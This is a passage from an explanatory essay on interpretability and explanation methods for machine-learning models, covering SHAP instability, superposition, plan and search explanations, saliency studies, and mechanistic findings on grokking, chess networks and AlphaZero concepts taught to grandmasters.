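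Some of the instability comes from the explanation method rather than from training. SHAP, a popular attribution method, estimates what a feature contributes by replacing other features with values from randomly sampled records and averaging the effect. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran it five times on the same trained network, sampling 100 records each time. On a set of 45,000 credit records, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of comparisons between runs. Lucie could phone the bank twice in one afternoon and hear two different main reasons for the same score from the same model. Retraining the model generally affected explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on small datasets, and less on large ones. So a different explanation after retraining does not by itself show that the model's reasons changed.

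However, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) retrained two image networks with several seeds and found that correlations computed from their attributions stayed stable. Such summary measures may be stable even when the explanations of single images change between seeds.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of driving-scene models, concludes that people should ask which reasons a good model could have used. That is sensible advice for a scientist studying borrowers or traffic, but one particular model refused Lucie, and she is entitled to ask about that one. If she learns that an equally accurate model would have accepted her, she has a further complaint that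 an explanation of the first model won't answer.

### More features than units

Training could have produced a different model, and the one it did produce is also hard to read. A property of the input, such as late payments, is often spread over many units in the network, and each unit helps represent many properties. This arrangement, called a distributed representation, makes the network much harder to read than if each unit stood for one property. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and people's names. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

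Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one way this can come about. They treat each property, or feature, as a direction in the space of the units' outputs. Two units give a flat plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still store three features there by placing their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

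Say the features are late payments, a recent house move and self-employment, present in strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$. The two units then hold the sum $av_1 + bv_2 + cv_3$. To read off late payments, a later layer measures how far this sum points along $v_1$. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so the reading is

$$a - \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

Reading one feature also picks up −0.5 times the value of each of the others. This is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

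| Features present at strength 1 | Reading: late payments | Reading: house move | Reading: self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Late payments and house move | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks use units that turn negative numbers into zero, which removes the errors in the first row. In the second row the readings are still half what they should be, and in the third an applicant with all three features looks the same as one with none. But if each feature independently applies to one applicant in 100, two or more coincide in only about three applicants in 10,000. The network can therefore represent a third feature while adding few errors, and the loss goes down.

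Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon.

This arrangement makes the model do worse on both halves of Weld and Bansal's test. The first unit's output is $a - \tfrac{1}{2}b - \tfrac{1}{2}c$, so a value of 0.5 could mean weak evidence of late payments, or strong evidence together with a house move. The model is also harder to control, because setting one number to zero no longer removes only one feature, whereas in the film-review model it did. If the bank tries to remove late payments by fixing the first unit at zero, the model also can't register that an applicant is self-employed and has just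 moved house, because those two features cancel in the second unit.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. A polysemantic unit also doesn't prove that superposition is present. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that two features can be at right angles to each other without being aligned with the units. Each unit then responds to both features, although a later layer can separate them perfectly. In some layers, engineers could rotate all the directions and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate without changing the network's outputs or its loss, so the loss does not favour aligning features with units. Methods exist for recovering features from trained networks, but they have to find the directions first.

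### Randomness, scale and data

Randomness in training helps determine which of many good models the bank ends up with, but it isn't what makes that model hard to read. If the bank fixed every random seed and ran the same software on the same hardware, it could get the same SmartCredit every time, and Lucie would be no better off.

A model's size affects how readable it is more than how arbitrary it is. Nobody can follow 150,000 weights, even if each one has a clear role. Size also increases the role of chance, since a model with more parameters than training cases can usually fit those cases in many ways. But the two-weight model was arbitrary despite being small, and larger models don't always disagree more. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a bigger image classifier, first trained on a much larger collection of photographs. Pairs of these copies disagreed on 6% of ordinary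 test images, compared with 16% for pairs of ResNet-50s. This comparison favours the bigger model, because its copies all shared the first stage of training and differed only in the last.

The data determine what training leaves unsettled. Collecting more cases like those it had would not have helped the bank separate Lucie's two incomes, but one case in which they differed would have been enough. The data also affect how a model stores features, because superposition helps only when features seldom occur together.

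### Learning from its own behaviour

SmartCredit's training cases existed before the network did. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training data by acting, and receives a reward that depends on how things turn out. AlphaZero learned this way from games against itself. In a basic version, the program samples an action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $R$, and updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

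where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gave to that action. Actions that earned a high reward become more likely.

Suppose the hospital robot learns its route like this, and the lobby and the service corridor now both earn a reward of 1. It starts by choosing each half the time, and one adjustable number sets the log-odds of choosing the lobby. With a step size of 1, a first trip through the lobby raises its probability from 50% to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%. If the first trip had gone through the corridor, the lobby's probability would have dropped to 38%. Averaged over the possible trips, the updates cancel, so nothing pulls the robot back towards an even split. A chance run of trips through the lobby can therefore leave it with a strong habit of avoiding the corridor, and the nurses might look for a reason that doesn't exist.

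Engineers usually subtract the average reward from $R$, which would stop the drift here because every reward equals the average. When rewards vary, chance still affects what the robot learns in a way that it doesn't in ordinary training. A robot that seldom uses the corridor gathers little evidence about it and may be slow to learn that the corridor has improved.

Rewards also tend to arrive late. If a program wins a game after 60 moves, the basic update makes all 60 more likely, including blunders that its opponent didn't exploit. Over many games the blunders should become less likely, but a harmless quirk that often accompanies winning may remain. The reward depends on the result and doesn't require play that people can understand, just as the loss didn't require readable weights.

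### What adversarial images reveal

This matters more because networks don't always rely on the same features as people. One piece of evidence is the panda that a recogniser relabelled as a gibbon, which Weld and Bansal reproduce from work by Goodfellow and colleagues. Such pictures are called adversarial examples, and attackers usually make them using the gradient. In training, the gradient gives the effect of each weight on the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates the effect of each pixel instead, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

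Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model adds up 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01 and all the changes push the total the same way, the total moves by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is 10. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.03. A person sees a faint speckle in both cases. Deep networks aren't simple sums, but they often behave much like one over very small changes.

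Superposition may also contribute. In the three-feature example, adding a little of both other features lowers the reading for late payments, even though late payments themselves haven't changed. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, and Shi and colleagues cite further work on this link from 2025 and 2026.

Adversarial images are weak evidence of how often a network errs on ordinary photographs, because an attacker searches for the worst possible change. A network fooled by one may still use ears and fur most of the time. But these images do show that labelling pandas correctly doesn't prove a network uses the same features people do. Networks may also have different weak points. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer stays random. A small shift in the inputs, designed against one such network,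 tripled its error but barely affected another that had been just as accurate before the shift.

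## How can a plan or a search be explained?

If a nurse wonders why the hospital robot goes through the lobby, the planner can search again without the lobby, and she can compare the two plans. If the first takes four minutes and the second takes six, she knows that avoiding the lobby would add two minutes. This works even if the planner examines millions of routes, because she only has to look at two plans and not the whole search tree.

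### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu, such as why the plan includes a certain action rather than leaving it out, and fills in the details.
2. The program turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the planning task.
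3. The original planner solves the constrained task.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan would also work for the original task.
5. The user sees both plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences in colour.
6. The user stops there or asks another question, which can add a further constraint.

Their running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, store two pallets in 20 minutes. Tom prepares a shelf after eight minutes and drives away, and Jerry later brings a pallet to it. Suppose a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare the shelf at least eight minutes later. In a new plan with that delay, Tom starts on the shelf at 17 minutes. Jerry has loaded the pallet by then but can't approach until Tom leaves at 22 minutes. The job now takes 27.5 minutes. The user can see that Tom prepares the shelf early so that Jerry won't have to wait.

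Any plan for the constrained task is also a plan for the original one. So if the planner finds the best plan both times, the second can't be better than the first, and the difference between them is how much worse the user's suggestion makes the plan. But on large tasks, planners often return a good plan rather than the best one. When Krarup and colleagues generated questions at random, the constraint from one question led the planner to a plan that took 171 units of time instead of 256. So a user who suspects there is a better plan may be right, and this method can find it.

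The median extra wait for an answer was under four seconds. But in 86 of 840 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit, which leaves the user unsure whether the suggestion is impossible or just hard to plan for. The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a pointless way. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't go to the pharmacy, the new plan might send it there and straight back.

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three plans and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive questions about a particular decision. In a second study, 20 volunteers questioned the warehouse plan and saw it alongside an alternative. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 for the half who saw the differences highlighted and 3 for the half who didn't. Since both groups saw the alternative plan, this comparison tested the highlighting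 rather than the contrastive method. The study also measured how well people felt they understood, but not whether they could predict the planner's choices. Some participants wanted the reasoning behind an action as well as its consequences.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A comparison of times convinces the nurse only if she believes the times. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the possibility that she and the robot have different pictures of the hospital. Their method looks for the smallest set of corrections to her picture that would make the robot's plan the best one in it. If $M_H$ is her picture, $\mathcal{E}$ the corrections, $\pi$ the robot's plan and $C$ the cost of a plan, the method solves

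$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C_{M_H+\mathcal{E}}(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} C_{M_H+\mathcal{E}}(\pi')$$

Suppose building work has changed the routes between the wards, and the nurse hasn't heard about it.

| Route | Minutes, according to the robot | Minutes, according to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Service corridor | 6 | 6 |
| Lobby | 9 | 4 |
| Footbridge | 8 | 5 |
| Basement | 15 | 12 |

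The robot takes the service corridor, but the nurse expected it to go through the lobby. Correcting only her figure for the lobby would make her expect the footbridge, and correcting only her figure for the footbridge would leave her expecting the lobby. She needs both corrections to see that the corridor is best, so the explanation consists of those two facts. She is also wrong about the basement, but that error makes no difference here. If she had asked only why the robot avoided the lobby, correcting the lobby figure would have been enough.

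A short explanation can become invalid when the robot later explains something else. Suppose the nurse also believes that a shortcut through the pharmacy takes three minutes but is blocked by a locked door. The door is actually open, but the shortcut takes seven minutes. If the robot later explains another delivery by telling her that the door is open, she will think it should have taken the shortcut the first time. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, which includes enough extra facts to stay valid whatever the robot explains next.

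The group tested the method with people in a follow-up of the same name, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). The setting was a search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had blocked some paths, so the robot's map differed from its commander's. In the first study, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 students who could write as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. The 10 told to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest set of changes that sufficed, as the algorithm does. Both groups tended to agree that map changes were necessary for explaining a plan, but were less sure that they were sufficient.

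In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations were usually right. But all the participants could ask for them, so the study can't show how many would have been right without explanations.

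A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect. On the second study's maps, plans that already looked best on the commander's map cost 16, while the robot's own best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed about 2.5 corrections to explain. Participants still asked for an explanation of the expected plans about a third of the time. The definition of a sufficient explanation assumes that people can work out the best plan once they have the right facts, and these participants may not have trusted themselves to do that.

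The method also requires knowing what the user believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of the original work. In the rescue game, the researchers knew the commander's beliefs because they had drawn the commander's map themselves. A hospital would have to find out what each nurse believes about each corridor. Krarup and colleagues avoid this requirement because their users only need to use the same names for objects and actions as the planner.

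A more serious objection, from Baier and Kaisers in *Explainable Search*, is that explanations of this kind pass information only from the machine to the person. This assumes that the machine is right and the person needs correcting. But the hospital robot's action model contained nothing about wet floors. If a nurse expects the robot to avoid the lobby because the cleaners are there, the method would have the robot "correct" her by telling her that the lobby is clear. The explanation would have succeeded by the method's own measure, but the robot would still skid. Baier and Kaisers want information to flow from the person to the machine as well.

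### Explaining Monte Carlo tree search

Both methods so far explain the task but not the planner's internal workings. But when a planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, its choice also depends on which branches it sampled and for how long. Baier and Kaisers argue that an explanation should draw on the search tree. A chess student who asks about a move learns little from a general account of how the program plays, or from a picture that highlights one corner of the board. She wants to know what could happen next, which possibilities the program explored and how it compared them. One answer will usually lead to another question, so Baier and Kaisers think explanation has to be a conversation.

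Several systems now try to explain plans or searches. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a transport service that assigns vehicles to passengers' trip requests. A language model sorts each question about a decision into one of 26 types and translates it into a formal statement. Ordinary code then checks the statement against the search tree. For some statements it reads one number from the tree, and for others it averages over many positions. The most complex statements compare two branches using computation tree logic, a notation for claims such as "on every path from here, the passenger arrives on time". The language model then puts the result into words.

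An and colleagues tested their system on 620 questions. With the language model Llama 3.1, it scored 68% on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 26% when Llama answered alone, but they didn't test whether the answers helped anyone. Also, a claim about every path in the tree covers only the paths that the search sampled. Lu and colleagues add that logic-based systems such as LogiEx need experts to redesign the question types and formulas even after small changes to the task.

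Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, look for explanations that work in any game. Programmers often add enhancements to make the basic algorithm play better, and many of these record useful statistics. One marks positions as proven wins or losses. Another records each move's average result across all the situations in which the search tried it, so the program can report that a move is usually poor but works well here. Kowalski and colleagues added these explanations to Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games, using templates to turn the statistics into sentences.

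Their examples vary in quality. In one, from the board game Breakthrough, the text states that the chosen move leads to a proven win in two turns, which is a good reason to play it. An example from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, is much less helpful. The text gives the chosen move a 54.91% chance of winning but adds that 95 other moves have a higher chance. The best of them is ahead by 45.09 percentage points, which would make it a certain win. The text also describes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins.

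The search probably tried most of those moves only a few times and happened to win, since it ran just 4,671 simulations and used 1,111 of them on the chosen move. The text doesn't give the number of tries behind each percentage, so a reader would conclude that the program had thrown away its chance to win. The text attributes the choice to another statistic from the enhancements, which may be true but won't mean much to a Gomoku player. Kowalski and colleagues offer these examples as a proof of concept and did not test them on players.

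### An answer that contradicts itself

Lu and colleagues (2026) have a language model work directly from the recorded tree, without the formal logic. The model first identifies which position and move a question is about. A rule-based check, which still involves a person, then decides whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it doesn't, the program runs more simulations from that point. The language model then writes an answer from the statistics.

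Extending the tree with new simulations is a good way to answer "what would have happened if?", but a riskier way to answer "why not?", because those simulations played no part in the decision. If the search stopped exploring a move after two bad results, those results are why the program didn't play it, even if 500 later simulations show that the move was fine.

The test used FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice where an agent has to reach a goal without sliding into a hole. Lu and colleagues wrote 21 questions. The language model identified the right position in 20 but the right move in only 15. They then checked whether each answer mentioned the key facts, such as the agent's decision and the risk. Fifteen of the 21 answers (71.4%) passed every check. These checks cover only whether the information is present, not whether it is accurate. Lu and colleagues leave user studies to future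 work.

They print one answer in full, to the question of why the agent chose Left. According to the answer, Left had the highest average value, and the agent rejected Down and Right because of their high risk. The answer ends with a list of figures.

| Move | Average value | Risk in the explanation | Risk in the closing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.733 | not given | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
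| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

If the figure of 78.4% is right, Down is the riskiest of the three moves and the explanation makes sense, but if 34.1% is right, Down is easily the safest and high risk can't be why the agent rejected it. A user who sees only the answer can't tell which figure is right. The keyword check looks for a mention of the risk, which an answer with either figure contains. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for being long and for ignoring other available moves, but they don't mention this contradiction. A simple program could have caught it by comparing each number in the answer with the tree.

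### Watching an agent act

Many game-playing agents don't search while they play. They use a trained network to rate the available actions, then take the highest-rated one. There is no search tree to examine, so researchers have tried showing people the agent's behaviour together with some information from the network.

People may first need help to see what the agent is doing. Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, asked 20 experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II to assess an AI player from a 16-minute recording. The player was actually a human professional, but the participants generally believed it was an AI. Working in pairs, they asked mostly about what was happening, and only about 10% of their questions were about why the player had or hadn't done something. Krarup's participants, who could take in a whole plan,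 asked "why?" more than 90% of the time. In StarCraft, events happen all over a large map, and participants missed some that mattered to them.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, avoided that problem by building a simpler game, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of four areas to attack. They tested two kinds of explanation. Saliency maps brighten the parts of the screen that most affect the network's ratings. Reward bars split each rating into the kinds of points that the agent expects to gain or lose:

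$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, and each $Q_c$ covers one kind of reward. If attacking a fort scores +120 for damage to enemies and −30 for harm to friends, its rating is 90. If attacking a tank scores +70 and −5, its rating is 65. The agent attacks the fort, and the bars show that it accepts more harm to friends in return for more damage to enemies. The bars are faithful to the decision because they add up to the rating the agent uses to choose, but they don't explain why the network expects those rewards.

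The 124 participants had never taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's action, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation if it had one. At the end they described how the agent worked. The group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Eight people noticed a fault in the agent, which predicted penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen reward bars.

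However, no group's predictions improved as the session went on. At three of the decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most. Some participants complained of confusion, and the group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. By Weld and Bansal's standard, which depends on prediction, the explanations hadn't made the agent more intelligible.

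Other studies of saliency maps fit this pattern. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. The maps did better at exposing a bad strategy in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), where one agent had learned to play Breakout by relying on "hint" dots on the screen. After watching ordinary video, 68% of viewers thought the agent mainly watched the ball, but after seeing the saliency maps, 68% picked out the dots. However, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used such maps and found that the explanations they drew from them were often subjective and impossible to test. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses, then changing the game to see whether the agent responds as expected.

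Another approach is to choose which moments people watch. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS method picks clips in which the agent's choice matters most, measured by the gap between its highest and lowest ratings for the available actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes two user studies that compare these clips with clips sampled evenly from the agent's play, a baseline from earlier work by Huber and colleagues. The studies test whether participants can rank the agent's priorities among the rewards, which is easier than predicting its next move. Baier and Kaisers point out that such summaries seem to assume a viewer who already knows what good play looks like.

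*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal et al., 2019) did find that explanations improved prediction. The explanations follow a chain of causes from an action to the agent's goal. In StarCraft, for instance, building barracks lets the agent train more soldiers, who can then destroy the enemy's buildings. People who received these explanations scored 10.90 on average when predicting what agents would do, compared with 8.53 for people who received none. Those given a more detailed version of the causal explanation scored 10.20, and those given a list of the relevant variables scored 8.97. The differences among the four groups were unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

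Krarup and colleagues doubt that these are explanations of the agent's decisions. In their view, a causal chain justifies an action by showing that it contributes to the goal, but does not show why the agent chose it. The two findings are compatible, because people who understand how a game works can often predict a competent agent, which does what the game rewards. The same chain would be less useful for predicting a quirk like the misplaced aversion to penalties in Anderson's agent.

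The original method also needed an expert to draw the diagram of causes. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) estimates the causal links from recorded games instead, although experts still choose the quantities to track, such as the number of enemy barracks. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the older diagrams explain little in games with many units, since anyone watching can see that attacking units destroy bases. In a small strategy game, experts found the new diagrams useful for inspecting an agent's overall strategy. That study was qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than the improvement in prediction that Madumal and colleagues measured.

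## How much can be learned by looking inside a trained network?

The methods so far explain a network's choices from outside, by showing people its behaviour, its ratings or the chain of events it takes part in. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a network's weights and activations to try to work out how it computes its answers. Activations are the numbers that units output for a particular input, such as the 13,483 that Lucie asked about. They vary between applicants, while the weights stay the same.

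### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe on SmartCredit's middle layer could tell which new applicants had late payments, that layer would have to contain the information, but SmartCredit might not use it. The probe may also do much of the computation needed to work out the fact, so researchers often train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

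Probes find only what someone thought to look for, but a sparse dictionary can find features that nobody has named in advance. A program learns a long list of directions such that adding a few of them, each multiplied by a strength, comes close to any given set of activations. This helps with superposition. In the earlier example with three features and two units, late payments together with a recent house move produced the activations (0.5, 0.87), which gave a wrong reading for every feature. A dictionary with the same three directions gives the correct reading if at most two directions can be used, in positive amounts. Under that limit, only a strength of 1 for late payments and 1 for the house move produces those activations.

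However, if the program had learned a fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87), it would report one feature instead of two. The features it finds therefore depend on how many directions it can learn and how strongly it favours short sums. People also have to name each direction, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and the name may not fit other inputs. Like a probe, a dictionary doesn't show whether the network uses the features found.

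To test that, researchers change some activations partway through the calculation and let the rest continue. They can set the activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching). Suppose the bank replaced Lucie's late-payment activations with those from a file without late payments, and her score rose from 550 to 610. The bank would then know that the network had used the original activations. It would learn less if her score stayed the same, because patching may miss effects spread over several components, as Cruz warns in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). An intervention can also put the network into a state that no real input produces, so researchers compare its effect with that of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

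### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in language models, to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

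The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.
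4. It does this for five frequencies and adds up the scores, giving each frequency its own weight.

With $k = 1$, the number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. With this frequency alone, 37 would score 1 and 38 would score 0.998, which is too close to be useful. The network actually used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2.

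Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. They also found that the rotation method had developed gradually during training, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. That accuracy rose suddenly later, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

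This is strong evidence, but the task was unusually easy to explain. Researchers already knew the right answers and had the Fourier transform, a mathematical tool for breaking a pattern into waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to related tasks, notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Anyone can predict the finished network's output by adding the numbers, so the explanation is more useful for predicting what happens if someone alters the network, or for measuring the network's progress during training before its accuracy improves.

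The same explanation may not apply to a similar network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. One-layer networks of a simpler type used half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 on a clock of 113, while transformers used far fewer. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm covers these cases. The mechanisms can differ even if this is true, since two networks might share a general method but carry it out differently. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of deleting a particular unit needs to know how her network carries out the method.

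Researchers are still working out exactly how a trained network uses these waves to add. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an answer for networks with two layers.

### Lookahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass, yet it is rated over 2600 on Lichess. It might play this well by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. Or it might have learned some form of lookahead during training, in which case its moves would be hard to explain for both reasons that Weld and Bansal give.

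The network has a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of future moves in the activations for the squares where pieces would land. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

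They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker version's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the calculation for the original, one square at a time. Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square where White's second move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. They left the square they had changed and the one where the first move lands out of the comparison, since both were bound to matter. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

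They also found a component that often carried information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. One number, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, controls how much information the component passes between those two squares. Setting that number to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe identified White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

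The probe shows that the network contains information about the future move, and the interventions show that it uses information from that square. But this evidence comes from hard puzzles that the network had solved. Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzle collection, and the results were weaker for the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also say they looked at only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. That matters for explaining a move because the person asking usually wants to know why the network chose it over a particular alternative.

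Cruz looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the square of one option's first move made the network more likely to choose the other option. Patching the square of its follow-up move often did the same. Cruz concludes that the network considers more than one line. But the moves' probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one option favours the others. The network could therefore process each line separately without ever comparing where they lead.

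Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to White's fourth move, although the probe's accuracy for that move was low. The components involved varied with the type of position, with one mattering most when checkmate was near and another mattering more in other positions. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

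Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that strong players could learn. They started with positions where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed on the best move. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it had rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations, involving as few units as possible, that separated the preferred line from the rejected ones:

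$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ denotes the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ denotes those after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The direction might represent something the preferred line increases, such as the activity of White's pieces. For ideas about preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. The method uses the search tree to choose which lines to compare and the network to find what distinguishes them, so it is meant to explain why AlphaZero preferred one line to another.

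Schut and colleagues filtered out directions that were of no use for teaching. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

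To test for novelty, the researchers collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both tests. A concept could pass the novelty test even if some human player had already had the idea.

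The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all leading grandmasters. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's move and main line for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results don't identify the players by name.

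| Player | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

One concept involved improving White's pieces while restricting Black's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's position around the king. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained in ordinary chess terms why it worked. The grandmaster had solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

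Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but player 4 improved by only one puzzle, and there was no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although the tests on early versions of AlphaZero included a comparison with training on random positions. The players may therefore have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its willingness to give up material for space, rather than the particular concepts. The final puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues say that difficulty varied. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

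### Words inside a language model

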